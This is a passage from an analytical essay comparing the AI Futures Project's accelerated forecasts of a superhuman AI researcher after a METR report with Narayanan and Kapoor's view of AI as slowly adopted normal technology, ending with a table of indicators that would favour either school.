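The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, now forecasts earlier dates because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers without it. In August, the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

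Lifland and colleagues take METR's report to mean that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that by November 2026. They then extrapolated using several methods, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because several of the methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures and would all be wrong if nostalgebraist's explanation is correct. They call their analysis of why the earlier model failed highly preliminary.

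Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, also a computer scientist, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adapt slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate this thesis, compare it with *AI 2027*, and argue that a middle ground between the two is hard to find. In a more recent note on a chart of automation at Anthropic, Narayanan distinguishes between several claims that commentators had conflated. Handing a task to AI doesn't automate the task, automating tasks doesn't automate the whole process, and automating the process doesn't guarantee faster progress.

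His main precedent is software, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Those companies ship products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks, so even full automation of the tasks would not suddenly change most office jobs. He also argues that individual researchers can become more productive while their field slows down, particularly if everyone relies on similar models and has similar ideas.

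The software precedent applies well to ordinary companies but less well to AI laboratories. A company that writes twice as much code still has to find customers who want it. A laboratory can test a better training method directly and use it in its next model without persuading anyone outside to adopt it. It is more likely to be limited by computing power or by judgment about what to try, though the evidence on both is still thin.

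The schools also disagree less about ordinary workplaces than their headline forecasts suggest, because Lifland and colleagues' 2028 figure is the date by which AI could do all white-collar work. If that AI arrived at the end of 2027 and firms handed over work along the logistic curve from a 6% start, half of firms would have done so by the end of 2031 at a growth rate of 0.7, or by early 2037 at 0.3. Reaching half within a year would take a growth rate of 2.75, about five times the pace at which US firms took up AI between 2023 and 2025. AI that capable might make this possible by redesigning the work itself, since an agent able to replace any consultant could presumably plan and carry out a reorganisation. But it would not speed up banks worried about liability or regulators who require a human signature.

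Several observations over the next two years would favour one school or the other.

| What to watch | Would favour the AI Futures Project | Would favour Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at Anthropic and OpenAI through 2027 | It keeps rising while computing power grows at its usual rate | It settles at about twice the old rate, or falls back |
| Human researchers at the laboratories | Companies stop hiring them because projects no longer need them | Companies still compete for them at the end of 2028 |
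| METR's tests of judgment | METR's staff find the tests that AI designs useful | Models improve mainly where software can check the answer |
| Smaller firms scaling agents, now 22% | The share jumps after a new model, even at firms that reorganised nothing | It climbs slowly, whichever models come out |

The pace of progress is the most informative of these for forecasts of what AI will be able to do, provided the companies publish it in a form that outsiders can check. The share of smaller firms scaling agents is more useful for forecasting when most work will be automated, and McKinsey's next survey should update that figure in 2027. Longer task horizons would help less than their prominence suggests, because both schools' views are compatible with AI completing month-long tasks in a test. They disagree about what a firm or a laboratory could then do without people.
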